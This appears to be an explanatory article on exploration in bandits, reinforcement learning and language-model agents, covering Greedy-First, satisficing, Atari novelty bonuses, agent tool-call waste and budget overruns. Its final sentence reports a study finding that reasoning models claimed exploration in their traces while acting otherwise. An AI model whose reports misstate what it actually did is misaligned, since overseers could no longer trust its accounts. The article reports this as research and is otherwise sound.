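Doctors may not know whether their patients vary enough, so Bastani and colleagues designed Greedy-First. It starts as a greedy algorithm and, after a set number of rounds, starts testing whether each arm is receiving varied enough data. For each arm, it sums X Xᵀ over the patients who received that arm and finds the smallest eigenvalue of the total. If this is below λ₀t/4 for any arm, the algorithm switches permanently to one that forces some trials of every arm. In the one-feature example, the threshold after 600 rounds is 25. Each patient adds x², which is at most 1, so an arm with fewer than 25 patients always fails the test. An arm that has received half of the patients will have a total of about 100.

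Greedy-First's regret grows logarithmically even without covariate diversity and with more than two arms, under standard assumptions for contextual bandits. It always switches to exploring eventually if one of the arms isn't best for any patient, since a good algorithm should give such an arm to fewer and fewer patients.

Bastani and colleagues simulated 1,000 random problems per setting, each with two arms, three features and 10,000 rounds. When the features were diverse, the greedy agent had the lowest regret and Greedy-First never switched to exploring. When they added a constant term, which violates the diversity condition, the greedy agent's average regret grew linearly because it got stuck in some runs. Greedy-First switched in 69 of the 1,000 runs when the arms' weights came from one normal distribution, and in 139 when they came from a mixture of two. In both of these settings, Greedy-First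 had lower average regret than the greedy agent, UCB-type methods and Thompson sampling; the last two explore in every run.

The results on medical data were more mixed. Each dataset became a bandit problem in which the agent earned 1 for assigning a patient to the correct class and 0 otherwise. Greedy choice and Greedy-First did best on two datasets, one of brain activity and one of eye movements. On fetal heart-rate data, the greedy agent got stuck making suboptimal choices, and Greedy-First did best. The fourth dataset concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, with low, medium and high doses as the arms. Very few patients needed the high dose. The greedy agent never gave it to anyone and still had the lowest regret, because the dataset ended before the other algorithms could make up for the reward they lost while learning who needed it.

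### Small random differences between cases

Covariate diversity requires each of the two arms to be better for a substantial share of patients. *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) drops this requirement in a different linear model, where each arm has its own features in each round and one list of weights applies to all arms. A news site, for instance, might use the same weights to predict clicks on every article. The agent then learns something about the other articles whenever it shows one, even if the same article is always the best choice.

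Their method is smoothed analysis, which tests whether an algorithm's worst cases persist under small random changes to its input. They assume that every feature includes a little Gaussian noise, which changes each round and which the agent sees as part of the feature. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that such noise limits a greedy agent's regret to order √T, even if an adversary chooses the features before the noise is added. If each arm has its own weights, greedy choice can fail unless the agent also starts with a substantial amount of data.

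Raghavan and colleagues show that the data a greedy agent collects are varied enough to simulate a run of any other algorithm on the same problem, using some number Y of real rounds for each simulated round. After t rounds, the greedy agent therefore has at least as much information as the other algorithm would have after t/Y rounds. Its regret, averaged over a prior distribution for the weights, is at most the best possible regret times a factor that grows like a power of ln T. The guarantee weakens as the noise shrinks. The proof requires the agent to receive its data in small batches, which is common in large online systems.

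Both this result and that of Bastani and colleagues assume that the designer has chosen the right reward formula and that the distribution of cases does not change. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) warns that "passive exploration" of this kind may fail when conditions change, and that it is hard to verify in practice whether the features vary enough. Greedy-First's test checks for this variation, but it uses only the patients' features, so it cannot detect a wrong reward formula.

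### Greedy choice that stays random

Recent work applies the same question to language models that learn from human preferences. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, treat each prompt as a context and each possible response as an arm. The training objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, with a strength of 1/η. For a given estimate of the rewards, the best policy is

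new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(η × estimated reward).

"Greedy" here means sampling from this policy without a bonus for uncertainty. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, every response keeps at least e^(−η) times its reference probability (37% of it at η = 1). The model therefore still produces responses whose rewards it has underestimated and can correct those estimates. Wu and colleagues prove that regret under greedy sampling grows only logarithmically.

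This protection disappears as the penalty weakens. At η = 10, an underrated response may keep only 1/22,000 of its original probability. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) prove a bound for greedy sampling that no longer depends on a common measure of how hard the set of possible reward functions is to explore. The bound contains the factor η × e^(2η), which is about 7 at η = 1 and about 5 billion at η = 10. They conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee under a strong penalty and UCB-style exploration under a weak one. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) also shows that regret grows slowly under greedy sampling, but it relies on a diversity assumption that may be too restrictive for training language models.

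In these papers, regret includes the penalty, so a model can have low regret without finding an excellent response that the reference model almost never gives.

### Stopping at a good enough arm

An agent can also over-explore by searching for the best arm when it could find a nearly equal one much sooner. The economist Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough option "satisficing". In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) study agents that only need an average reward above a threshold. If such an agent is also allowed a small chance of being wrong, it can stop exploring after a finite number of trials, whereas an agent that must be certain has to keep exploring.

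Russo and Van Roy (2018) show in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* how much constant exploration can lower rewards when there are infinitely many arms. In their example, each arm pays a fixed reward that one try reveals exactly, and the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some untried arm is always better than the best one found so far, so Thompson sampling tries a new arm in every round and earns an average of 0.5.

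A satisficing agent that stops at the first arm above 0.95 needs about 20 tries, because one arm in 20 is that good. It then earns an average of 0.975 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, it collects about 965, compared with 500 for Thompson sampling. If trying an untested arm carried a 1% risk of an accident, Thompson sampling would cause about ten accidents over those rounds, while the satisficing agent would cause an accident in about a fifth of runs.

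The right tolerance depends on how long the agent will go on choosing. With a tolerance of ε, the search takes about 1/ε tries and loses about 0.5 on each, and the agent then gives up an average of ε/2 per round. The total loss over T rounds is about

0.5/ε + εT/2,

which is smallest when ε is 1/√T. For 1,000 rounds, the best tolerance is about 0.03. Over a million rounds, a tolerance of 0.05 would lose about 25,000, while 0.001 would lose about 1,000.

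When rewards are noisy, trying an arm once does not reveal its value. Satisficing Thompson sampling therefore draws a plausible value for each arm it has tried, checks the arms in the order it first tried them, and plays the first whose drawn value is within the tolerance of the best possible reward. If none qualifies, it tries a new arm. With a tolerance of zero, this is ordinary Thompson sampling.

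Russo and Van Roy tested satisficing Thompson sampling on 250 arms with a tolerance of 0.05, and its regret per round fell much faster at first than ordinary Thompson sampling's. Another test, modelled on choosing advertisements, had 400 arms whose rewards depended partly on shared features and partly on the individual arm. Over the first 50 rounds, satisficing Thompson sampling averaged a reward of 1.21 per round, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling. A satisficing version that ignored the shared features averaged 0.79, so much of the gain came from combining satisficing with the information one arm gives about others.

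### Who bears the cost

Regret sums losses regardless of who suffers them. When the arms are treatments and each round is a different patient, a patient who receives a treatment for the sake of information is put at a disadvantage so that later patients can benefit. Slivkins and colleagues note that people may consider this unfair. Raghavan and colleagues note that it may be unethical or even illegal in medicine, and Bastani and colleagues raise the same concern about giving a patient any treatment other than the one that looks best for them.

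Arms A and B from the first section have expected success rates of about 0.60 and 0.43 under their beta distributions. On present evidence, the next patient who gets B therefore has a chance of success about 17 percentage points lower than with A. Further trials could reveal that B is the better treatment, which would help later patients. Whether the trials are worthwhile depends on how likely that is and how many patients are still to come, but either way, the patients who get B in them have a lower expected chance of success.

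The reply to the ethical objection is that too little exploration also harms patients, though those patients are harder to identify because they come later. In the warfarin data, the greedy agent gave the wrong dose to every patient who needed the high dose. Its low regret hid these errors because few patients needed that dose and the score counted all wrong doses equally. Bastani and colleagues point out that greedy choice would perform poorly if mistakes harmed these patients more than others.

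Leaving the choice to patients would not solve the problem. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, model people who see all earlier results and each make a few choices in their own interest. They prove that, with two uncertain options and a small penalty per trial, these people explore too little as a group, even though an early trial can improve a person's own later choices. There is always some chance that the group gives up on the better option for good, and average regret grows linearly.

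When a treatment fails the Greedy-First test, doctors can decide whether to assign it to randomly chosen patients or drop it and continue with the other treatments. Bastani and colleagues also mention "conservative" bandit algorithms, which limit the total loss relative to an existing policy such as standard care. That limit applies to all patients together, so an individual patient can still receive a much worse treatment.

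## Exploration bonuses in Atari games

Varied patients can give a greedy agent all the data it needs, but in some problems an agent gets almost no useful data by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the agent has to get through rooms full of traps and gets no reward until it reaches the first key. For years, researchers used the game as their main test of exploration. Many of their methods give the agent a bonus, a form of intrinsic reward, for reaching unfamiliar situations.

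### Why random play fails

To reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) multiplies the chances of completing these five stages to get the chance of reaching the key. If a random player had a one-in-ten chance at each stage, it would get the key in one attempt in 100,000. If the next reward took five more such stages, it would get both in one attempt in 10 billion. Salimans and Chen put the actual rate at about one reward per half a million random steps. Every attempt earns zero until the agent gets the key, so the agent cannot tell a near miss from an immediate failure.

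*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the values in Q-learning, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames of epsilon-greedy play. Poor exploration may not be the only cause, since an agent can find a rare reward and still fail to learn from it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that even a random agent finds the key every few hundred thousand steps, and that later learning algorithms reach about 2,500 points without any special exploration method.

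### Counting visits

A count-based bonus adds β/√N to the reward for an action that the agent has tried N times in a given state, where β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one trial, 0.1 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000. This works if there are few states, but in an Atari game the same arrangement of pixels rarely occurs twice, so almost every count stays at zero or one.

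Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which also rises when the agent sees similar screens. A density model assigns each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. Then

pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

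If seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is 1. If the probability rises only to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is about 10, because a model that has seen many similar screens changes little after another one. The bonus was 0.05/√(pseudo-count + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100. Within 50 million frames, the agent was consistently getting through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level. One run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

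### Rewarding prediction errors

In the basic version of prediction-error curiosity, a model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the bonus is the size of the error. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested such a bonus on 14 Atari games. The bonus generally sped up learning but lowered the score on Q\*bert, where a dramatic change in the game made the predictions poor almost everywhere. Nearly every state then earned the same bonus, so the bonus could not guide the agent's exploration.

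*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) tried to limit the predictions to what matters for the agent. Its method has three steps:

1. A network turns each screen into a short list of features. It learns them by helping an "inverse model" work out, from two successive screens, which action the agent took.
2. A "forward model" predicts the next screen's features from the current features and the action.
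3. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction.

There is no reason for the features to describe anything the agent's actions do not affect. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from this that the agent should earn nothing for watching unpredictable events in the background.

Random network distillation, a method from Burda and colleagues, uses two networks. The "target" network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The "predictor" network trains on the screens the agent has visited, learning to reproduce the target's numbers for each screen rather than to predict future screens. The bonus is the predictor's squared error, which is small for screens like those it has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones.

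With this bonus, the agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 without it and 4,753 for an average human player. The standard run used 1.97 billion frames. In a separate experiment with fewer copies of the game running in parallel, one run visited all 24 rooms and finished the first level once.

The agent also tended to play near danger. Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or moved in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments kept earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. They had also designed the bonus to continue after "game over", so that the prospect of losing future bonuses would not make the agent too cautious. That is reasonable in a game that restarts, but it removes part of the penalty for dying.

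Methods that restore saved game states reached much higher scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* than exploration bonuses did. Salimans and Chen started their agent just before the end of a human demonstration and moved the starting point back as it learned. The agent scored 74,500, but only about 10,000 when the game randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. *Go-Explore* (2019), which also restored saved states, found a little-known bug in the game. Restoring a saved state can undo any mistake, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

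### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues list four reasons a prediction can be wrong. The predictor may have seen too few similar cases, the outcome may be random, the predictor may lack the information or capacity it needs, or training may have failed to find the best available predictor. Only the lack of similar cases is a good reason to explore. In the "noisy-TV" thought experiment, an agent that earns a bonus for every error stays in front of a screen of static because it can never predict the next picture.

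An information-gain bonus shrinks as an agent learns about a random process, while a prediction-error bonus can stay high indefinitely. For a fair coin, the best prediction for each flip is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, so a prediction-error bonus is as large for the thousandth flip as for the first. Information gain measures only how much the agent's beliefs about the coin change. If the agent initially considers every bias equally likely, the first flip yields an average of 0.28 bits, and a flip after 50 heads and 50 tails yields about 0.007.

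Bellemare and colleagues note that information gain is often impractical to compute for large models. Model disagreement is a substitute that takes less computation. The agent trains several models from different random starting points and earns a bonus where their predictions differ. After enough coin flips, all the models predict 0.5 and the bonus disappears, even though each model still has prediction error on every flip. Burda and colleagues relate random network distillation to this idea, since its error can be used to estimate how much a set of such models would disagree.

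The noisy-TV problem also arose in Atari games that had no television on screen. For comparison, Burda and colleagues trained an agent whose bonus was the error in predicting the next screen's features. On Montezuma's Revenge, it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and scored 400 points. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway. Features that ignore events outside the agent's control would probably not have helped, because the randomness affected the agent's own movements.

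Random network distillation avoids this problem because the target network's output for a given screen is fixed. But static produces a new image each time, so the bonus fades only if the predictor learns to generalise across such images.

### The same learning algorithm with different bonuses

Researchers had tested these bonuses with different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so it was hard to tell how much the bonuses contributed. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines each bonus with the same algorithm, Rainbow, an improved successor to DQN. It tunes each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, then tests it on a standard set of 60 Atari games. The table gives average scores over five runs of 200 million frames on the seven hard games with rare rewards and four easy ones.

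| Game | Epsilon-greedy | Pseudo-counts | Curiosity (learned features) | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | | | | |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 1,684 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −7 | −36 | −2 |
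| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| **Easy** | | | | |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 14,856 | 17,287 | 18,773 |
| Beam Rider | 5,791 | 5,434 | 6,499 | 6,416 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 11,821 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 4,936 | 3,232 |

All the bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge, but none gave a clear gain on the other six hard games, and all did worse than epsilon-greedy on Gravitar. The differences on Private Eye mean little because scores on that game vary so much. For example, a second version of pseudo-counts averaged 26,765 there after 100 million frames but 12,211 after 200 million.

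On the four easy games, pseudo-counts did much better than epsilon-greedy on Seaquest and worse on the other three. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them by a similar amount on others. Only Noisy Networks, which uses no bonus and explores by adding random noise to the network's weights, consistently improved scores.

When Ali Taïga and colleagues adjusted two of the bonuses on five other games instead, the overall result did not change. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games either, except with random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may make bonuses redundant. Rainbow stores past experience and replays the most instructive moments more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus for repeating it.

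The learning algorithm does seem to matter. In Burda and colleagues' experiments with a different algorithm, random network distillation raised the average score on Venture from 0 to 1,859. Rainbow scored 1,592 on that game with epsilon-greedy alone.

The benchmark does not show how well random network distillation can perform at its best. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga and colleagues say that they used only the method's bonus formula and left out other techniques that were critical to the original result. The benchmark also does not show that bonuses necessarily hurt performance when rewards are frequent. In *PC-MLP* (2021), Song and Sun report strong results on such tasks for an agent that plans with a learned model and receives a bonus where it has little past data.

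### The bias that a bonus leaves

As the first section explained, a steady bonus can make an agent prefer a worse routine. A fading bonus has the same effect until it is smaller than the difference in reward. Suppose a familiar route gives a reward of 1 and has almost no bonus left, while another gives 0.9 plus a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken it. The agent prefers the worse route until it has taken that route 100 times. If the worse route gives 0.99, the agent prefers it until it has taken it 10,000 times.

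A bonus of 1/N would instead fade after 10 and 100 trips. But Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus shrinks this fast can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, because it may stop exploring too soon. They show that the same is true of bonuses proportional to information gain, so the property that protects an agent from the noisy television can also make it explore too little.

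*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) identifies a second problem: the bonus changes faster than the policy. An agent that updates its policy only between episodes may go to the most novel state and stay there for the whole episode, even though the state stops being novel after a few steps. If the agent learns from stored experience, the stored bonuses are also out of date.

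Their remedy, DEEP, trains two policies on the same data. The task policy learns only from the task reward, and the exploration policy learns only from the bonus, which the agent recalculates with current counts. During training, the agent chooses actions with

probability ∝ task policy's probability × exploration policy's probability.

If the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the exploration policy gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the agent takes them with probabilities of about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. After training, the agent uses only the task policy.

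Whitney and colleagues tested this on a 40 × 40 grid with one goal, starting each agent with 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy. An agent without a bonus quickly learned the best route and stopped exploring. An agent with an ordinary bonus kept visiting new states even in tests. DEEP learned the route as fast as the agent without a bonus, and explored far more during training than the agent with the ordinary bonus. On simulated robot tasks, DEEP didn't hurt performance when rewards were frequent, and it needed several times less data when they were rare.

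Using separate policies for exploration and final behaviour keeps the bonus from influencing the latter. The risks of training remain, because the agent still acts partly on the exploration policy while it learns.

### When a bonus helps an agent that needs memory

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, found that the benefit of a bonus depends on how the agent gets its information. They combined five kinds of neural memory, and one network without memory, with two bonuses that reward novelty within an episode. They ran each combination ten times on each of three small tasks.

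In one task, the agent has to find an object near its starting point, remember it and choose the matching object at a distant junction. It sees only a 3 × 3 patch of the grid, so it has to search for the first object. With one type of memory and no exploration bonus, eight of the ten runs reached a steady success rate of 75%, after a median of 12.6 million steps. With a bonus called NovelD, all ten reached it, after a median of 0.7 million steps. Without a bonus, agents with three other types of memory never reached that rate and did no better than guessing.

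In another task, the agent sees ten symbols, one after another, and has to repeat them in reverse order. Neither bonus had any real effect. The symbols appear on a fixed schedule whatever the agent does, so exploring gives it no extra information. In the basic version of both tasks, the reward comes only at the end, so rare reward alone does not explain the difference.

The third task shows that an agent must retain information as well as find it. The agent must follow an invisible path, and each step off the path sends it back to the start. One bonus raised the success rate from 17% to 63% in an agent with the best memory, but only from 14% to 17% in an agent with another type of memory. In an agent without memory, the bonus lowered the success rate from 6% to almost zero.

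Malegaonkar and colleagues then added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. This left the best policy unchanged, because a perfect agent never leaves the path. But without a bonus, the success rate fell to zero with every type of memory. The agents learned to stay on squares they had already found to be safe, and in the runs checked in detail they never reached the goal in 20 million steps. Either bonus brought the success rate back to between 55% and 59% with the two best types of memory, even though NovelD's average bonus per step was less than a third of the penalty.

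A bonus can also hurt performance when the reward already guides the agent well. When Malegaonkar and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 0.1 for each step forward along the path, agents with one type of memory had a success rate of 75% without a bonus. Adding a bonus that rewards novelty at every step lowered this to 61%, while the rate was 78% with NovelD, which rewards only the first visit to a state in each episode.

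## Language model agents that explore too little or spend too much

A language model agent usually has to explore within a single task while the model stays fixed, whereas an Atari agent explores over millions of frames and gradually changes its neural network. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file, searching the web or running code, and receives the result before choosing the next one. Anything it discovers exists only in its context, the text it processes before each step. Each step takes time and money, and later steps take more because the model processes all the earlier results again.

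Such an agent can under-explore or keep paying for steps that reveal nothing useful, sometimes in the same run.

### Staying near an early find

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, built three search tasks in which a poor solution is easy to find and a much better one takes wider exploration:

- **Curve:** The agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve, and each query reveals the height at one point. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high.
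- **Tree:** The agent explores branching paths. Some pay well at first and then hardly improve, while others start low and rise steadily to the highest rewards.
- **Conditions:** The agent sets 15 true-or-false variables to satisfy as many of 120 hidden conditions as possible. Eighty of these are copies of one condition on four variables, which a random setting satisfies one time in 16.

The score is the best result found, as a fraction of the maximum. For comparison, JafariRaviz and colleagues wrote a program of a few lines for each task. The program for the curve spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point so far. With 48 queries, these programs scored 0.97 on the curve, 0.96 on the tree and 0.84 on the conditions. GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning setting, scored 0.72, 0.63 and 0.78 on the same three tasks. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite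 and three small Qwen models also scored lower than the programs on every task. More reasoning did not reliably raise scores, and it lowered GPT-5 mini's score on the curve from 0.77 to 0.58.

The agents used their budget. In one failed run, Qwen2.5-7B spread its first six queries across the curve and placed the other 42 near the low hills.

Dividing the query budget among several runs often worked better than using it all in one. With four independent runs of 12 queries instead of one run of 48, GPT-5's best result on the tree rose from 0.63 to 0.94, although its score on the conditions fell slightly. A single run could have made the same 48 queries, so splitting cannot beat the best single-run strategy, but it helps when the later queries in a long run add little. For example, if a run of 24 queries succeeds 20% of the time and a run of 48 succeeds 25% of the time, two independent short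 runs have a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance of at least one success.

JafariRaviz and colleagues also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the curve from 0.33 to as much as 0.62 by periodically replacing its history with a summary that pointed out unexplored gaps. They designed these tasks to contain traps, so the results do not show how often agents miss better solutions in ordinary work.

### Exploring before the task is known

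In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore text-based environments for up to 100 steps before giving them a task. The three environments were a household, a simulated world for science experiments and a crafting game. For each one, the researchers listed what a good explorer should discover, such as locations, objects and possible actions, and measured how much of the list the agent covered. Claude Opus 4.5 covered an average of 89.5%, GPT-4.1 49.3%, Llama 3.1 8B 30.9%, Qwen3-4B 28.5% and Qwen2.5-7B 22.2%.

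Some agents covered little because they stopped early. GPT-4.1 explored the household environment for an average of 25 steps and found about half of the items on the list. Other agents took many more steps but still found little. In the science environment, Llama 3.1 8B covered 34% in 98 steps, while GPT-4.1 covered 39% in 51 steps.

Ye and colleagues then had the same model, Qwen3-4B, attempt the tasks using each explorer's notes. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points, and notes from GPT-4.1 raised it by 2.0. Notes from the three smaller models lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 points. In the household environment, ten steps of exploration lowered the success rate even when the explorer was specially trained, probably because sparse notes distract the model more than they help it.

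Ye and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B for task success alone narrowed its exploration, reducing coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%, even though the reward measured real success. They also tried mixing in one exploration run, rewarded for coverage, for every five task runs. The resulting model solved 77.2% of tasks without exploring first, compared with 73.9% for the model trained only on tasks. Adding a free exploration phase before the task raised the mixed-training model's success rate to 79.5% but slightly lowered that of the task-only model.

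### Wasted searches, repeats and loops

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, looked for wasted tool calls in 221 runs by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. They used another language model to review each call, and it classified 68% as calls the agents could have skipped or merged with others without losing the evidence for the answer.

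Only some of these calls are over-exploration, such as following an irrelevant lead. An agent that repeats a search and gets the same results is not exploring. Ye and colleagues also counted runs in which the agent saw a useful clue but did not follow it, which is closer to under-exploration. The table covers the 183 runs with at least one removable call.

| Problem | Share of these runs | Wrong answers in runs with this problem |
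|---|---|---|
| Calls that added no relevant information | 91% | 42% |
| Repeats of an earlier call | 63% | 68% |
| Useful clues left unused | 42% | 74% |

Many runs had more than one problem. Hard questions may also cause both loops and wrong answers, so these figures do not show how many errors the loops caused.

An agent can waste calls and explore too little in the same run. In one example, Qwen3.5-9B never opened a link to a World Bank table with the data it needed, though the link appeared in six sets of search results. It used all 20 of its permitted calls, only five of which advanced the task, and gave no answer.

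CARE-PO also reduces such waste through training. It penalizes calls in proportion to an estimate of how many the task needs, counts exact repeats twice and adds a penalty for missing evidence. At the setting that favors fewer calls, Qwen3.5-27B cut its calls per GAIA question from 10.7 to 5.2, while its success rate rose from 51% to 57%. Qwen3.5-9B went from 8.3 calls to 3.4 and still answered about 40% of questions correctly.

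Penalizing calls can also make agents explore too little. About a fifth of the calls that Qwen3.5-9B stopped making were necessary, according to the judge. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that mostly require combining two facts, its success rate fell from 76% to 63%. An earlier method, which compares each run with the shortest successful one, caused Qwen3.5-27B to make almost no calls.

### Budgets and runaway costs

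An agent that could predict how many more resources it would need could give up on a hopeless task early. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, searching for information, fixing software bugs and managing a warehouse. After recording each run, the researchers showed the model the run up to each step, and the model had to give a range for the resources still needed or declare the task impossible.

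On every task, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. For successful bug fixes, GPT-5.2 Instant did best, with the true cost falling within its predicted range 44% of the time, compared with 6.5% for Qwen3-235B. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget.

Even these late warnings were useful. Stopping each run when the model first declared success impossible would have saved between 28% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for, in failed runs. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings do not account for the tokens used to ask for the estimates.

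*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of overspending from public reports on 21 open-source agent projects. One user lost about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of a loop in the process that compacts its context. Khan chose projects partly because they had such reports, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

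Retry loops are the largest group in the catalogue, with 27 of its 110 entries. Of the 110, 63 are confirmed overruns and 47 are feature requests, acknowledged gaps or borderline cases. Two people who sorted the entries into groups agreed only moderately. An agent in a retry loop spends money without exploring, so making it explore less would not fix the problem.

A limit on the number of steps does not reliably limit spending, because one step can be very expensive. In one catalogued case, a single model call used up to two million tokens. In Khan's test with a cap of about half a cent, agents with only a step limit spent up to 14 times that amount. Software that checks the cost after each call can still let a call exceed the cap. To enforce a firm cap, the software has to reserve the highest likely cost before each call. It also has to stop several agents from drawing on the same money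 at once. Agents overspent in all 30 of Khan's trials without this protection and in none with it.

### When another step is worth its cost

A cap limits the damage but does not help the agent choose which steps to take. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) study the rule that an agent should explore while the expected gain exceeds the reward lost by exploring. In their model, a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and each exploratory step multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A lower γ means that each step reduces the reward more.

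Suppose a coding agent has one attempt at reading a data file, and there is a 70% chance that commas separate the columns and a 30% chance that semicolons do. If success without testing is worth 1, guessing commas has an expected value of 0.7. Testing first would reveal the separator and guarantee success, but success after a test is worth only γ. The agent should therefore test if γ is 0.9 and guess if γ is 0.6. If the file's name raises the chance of commas to 95%, the agent should guess in both cases. Like a satisficing agent, it can stop before it is certain, but when it stops depends on how much value it would lose by taking another step.

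Most searches do not guarantee a correct answer. An agent should then search if

γ × chance of being right after searching > chance of being right without searching.

In a test with 1,000 factual questions, Qwen3-8B answered 22.6% correctly from memory and 57.8% when it always looked up information first. For a question with those chances of a correct answer, a search is worthwhile if γ is above 0.226 / 0.578, or about 0.39.

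Ding and colleagues varied γ between 0.1 and 0.65. Without reasoning, the model searched for 98% of questions, regardless of the cost, and earned an average reward of 0.244. With reasoning, it searched for 61% and earned 0.283. Its reward rose to 0.293 when they also gave it an estimate of its chance of being right without a search. They had to correct the model's confidence ratings using other questions, because the raw ratings were far too inaccurate for the rule.

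In a file-reading task, ordinary reinforcement learning alone did not teach the agent the rule. The agent always tested the format before running its code, even when running the code carried only a small penalty. An agent trained with estimates of the likely formats adapted to the penalties, but its average reward was only slightly higher, 0.268 compared with 0.259.

### Results from late 2026

Newer models still make both kinds of mistake. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models 60 measurements each to find the best of 160,000 candidates in a simulated laboratory. The measurements are noisy, so a high reading may be luck. Here repeating a measurement does provide information, but it uses up a chance to try a new candidate. The table compares the models with a simple program on artificial data and on real data for the protein GB1. The best candidate in each dataset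 has a value of 8.76.

| | Re-tests, artificial data | Value of final pick | Re-tests, GB1 | Value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple program | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

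Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent most of their budget on re-tests and so missed better candidates. They seem to have run short of new candidates worth trying, since all three re-tested less when given a list of untried ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little on the artificial data. It explored about as well as the simple program but often chose its winner after a single lucky reading.

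An agent's own account of its exploration can be misleading. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, yet chose experiments close to those they had already tried.

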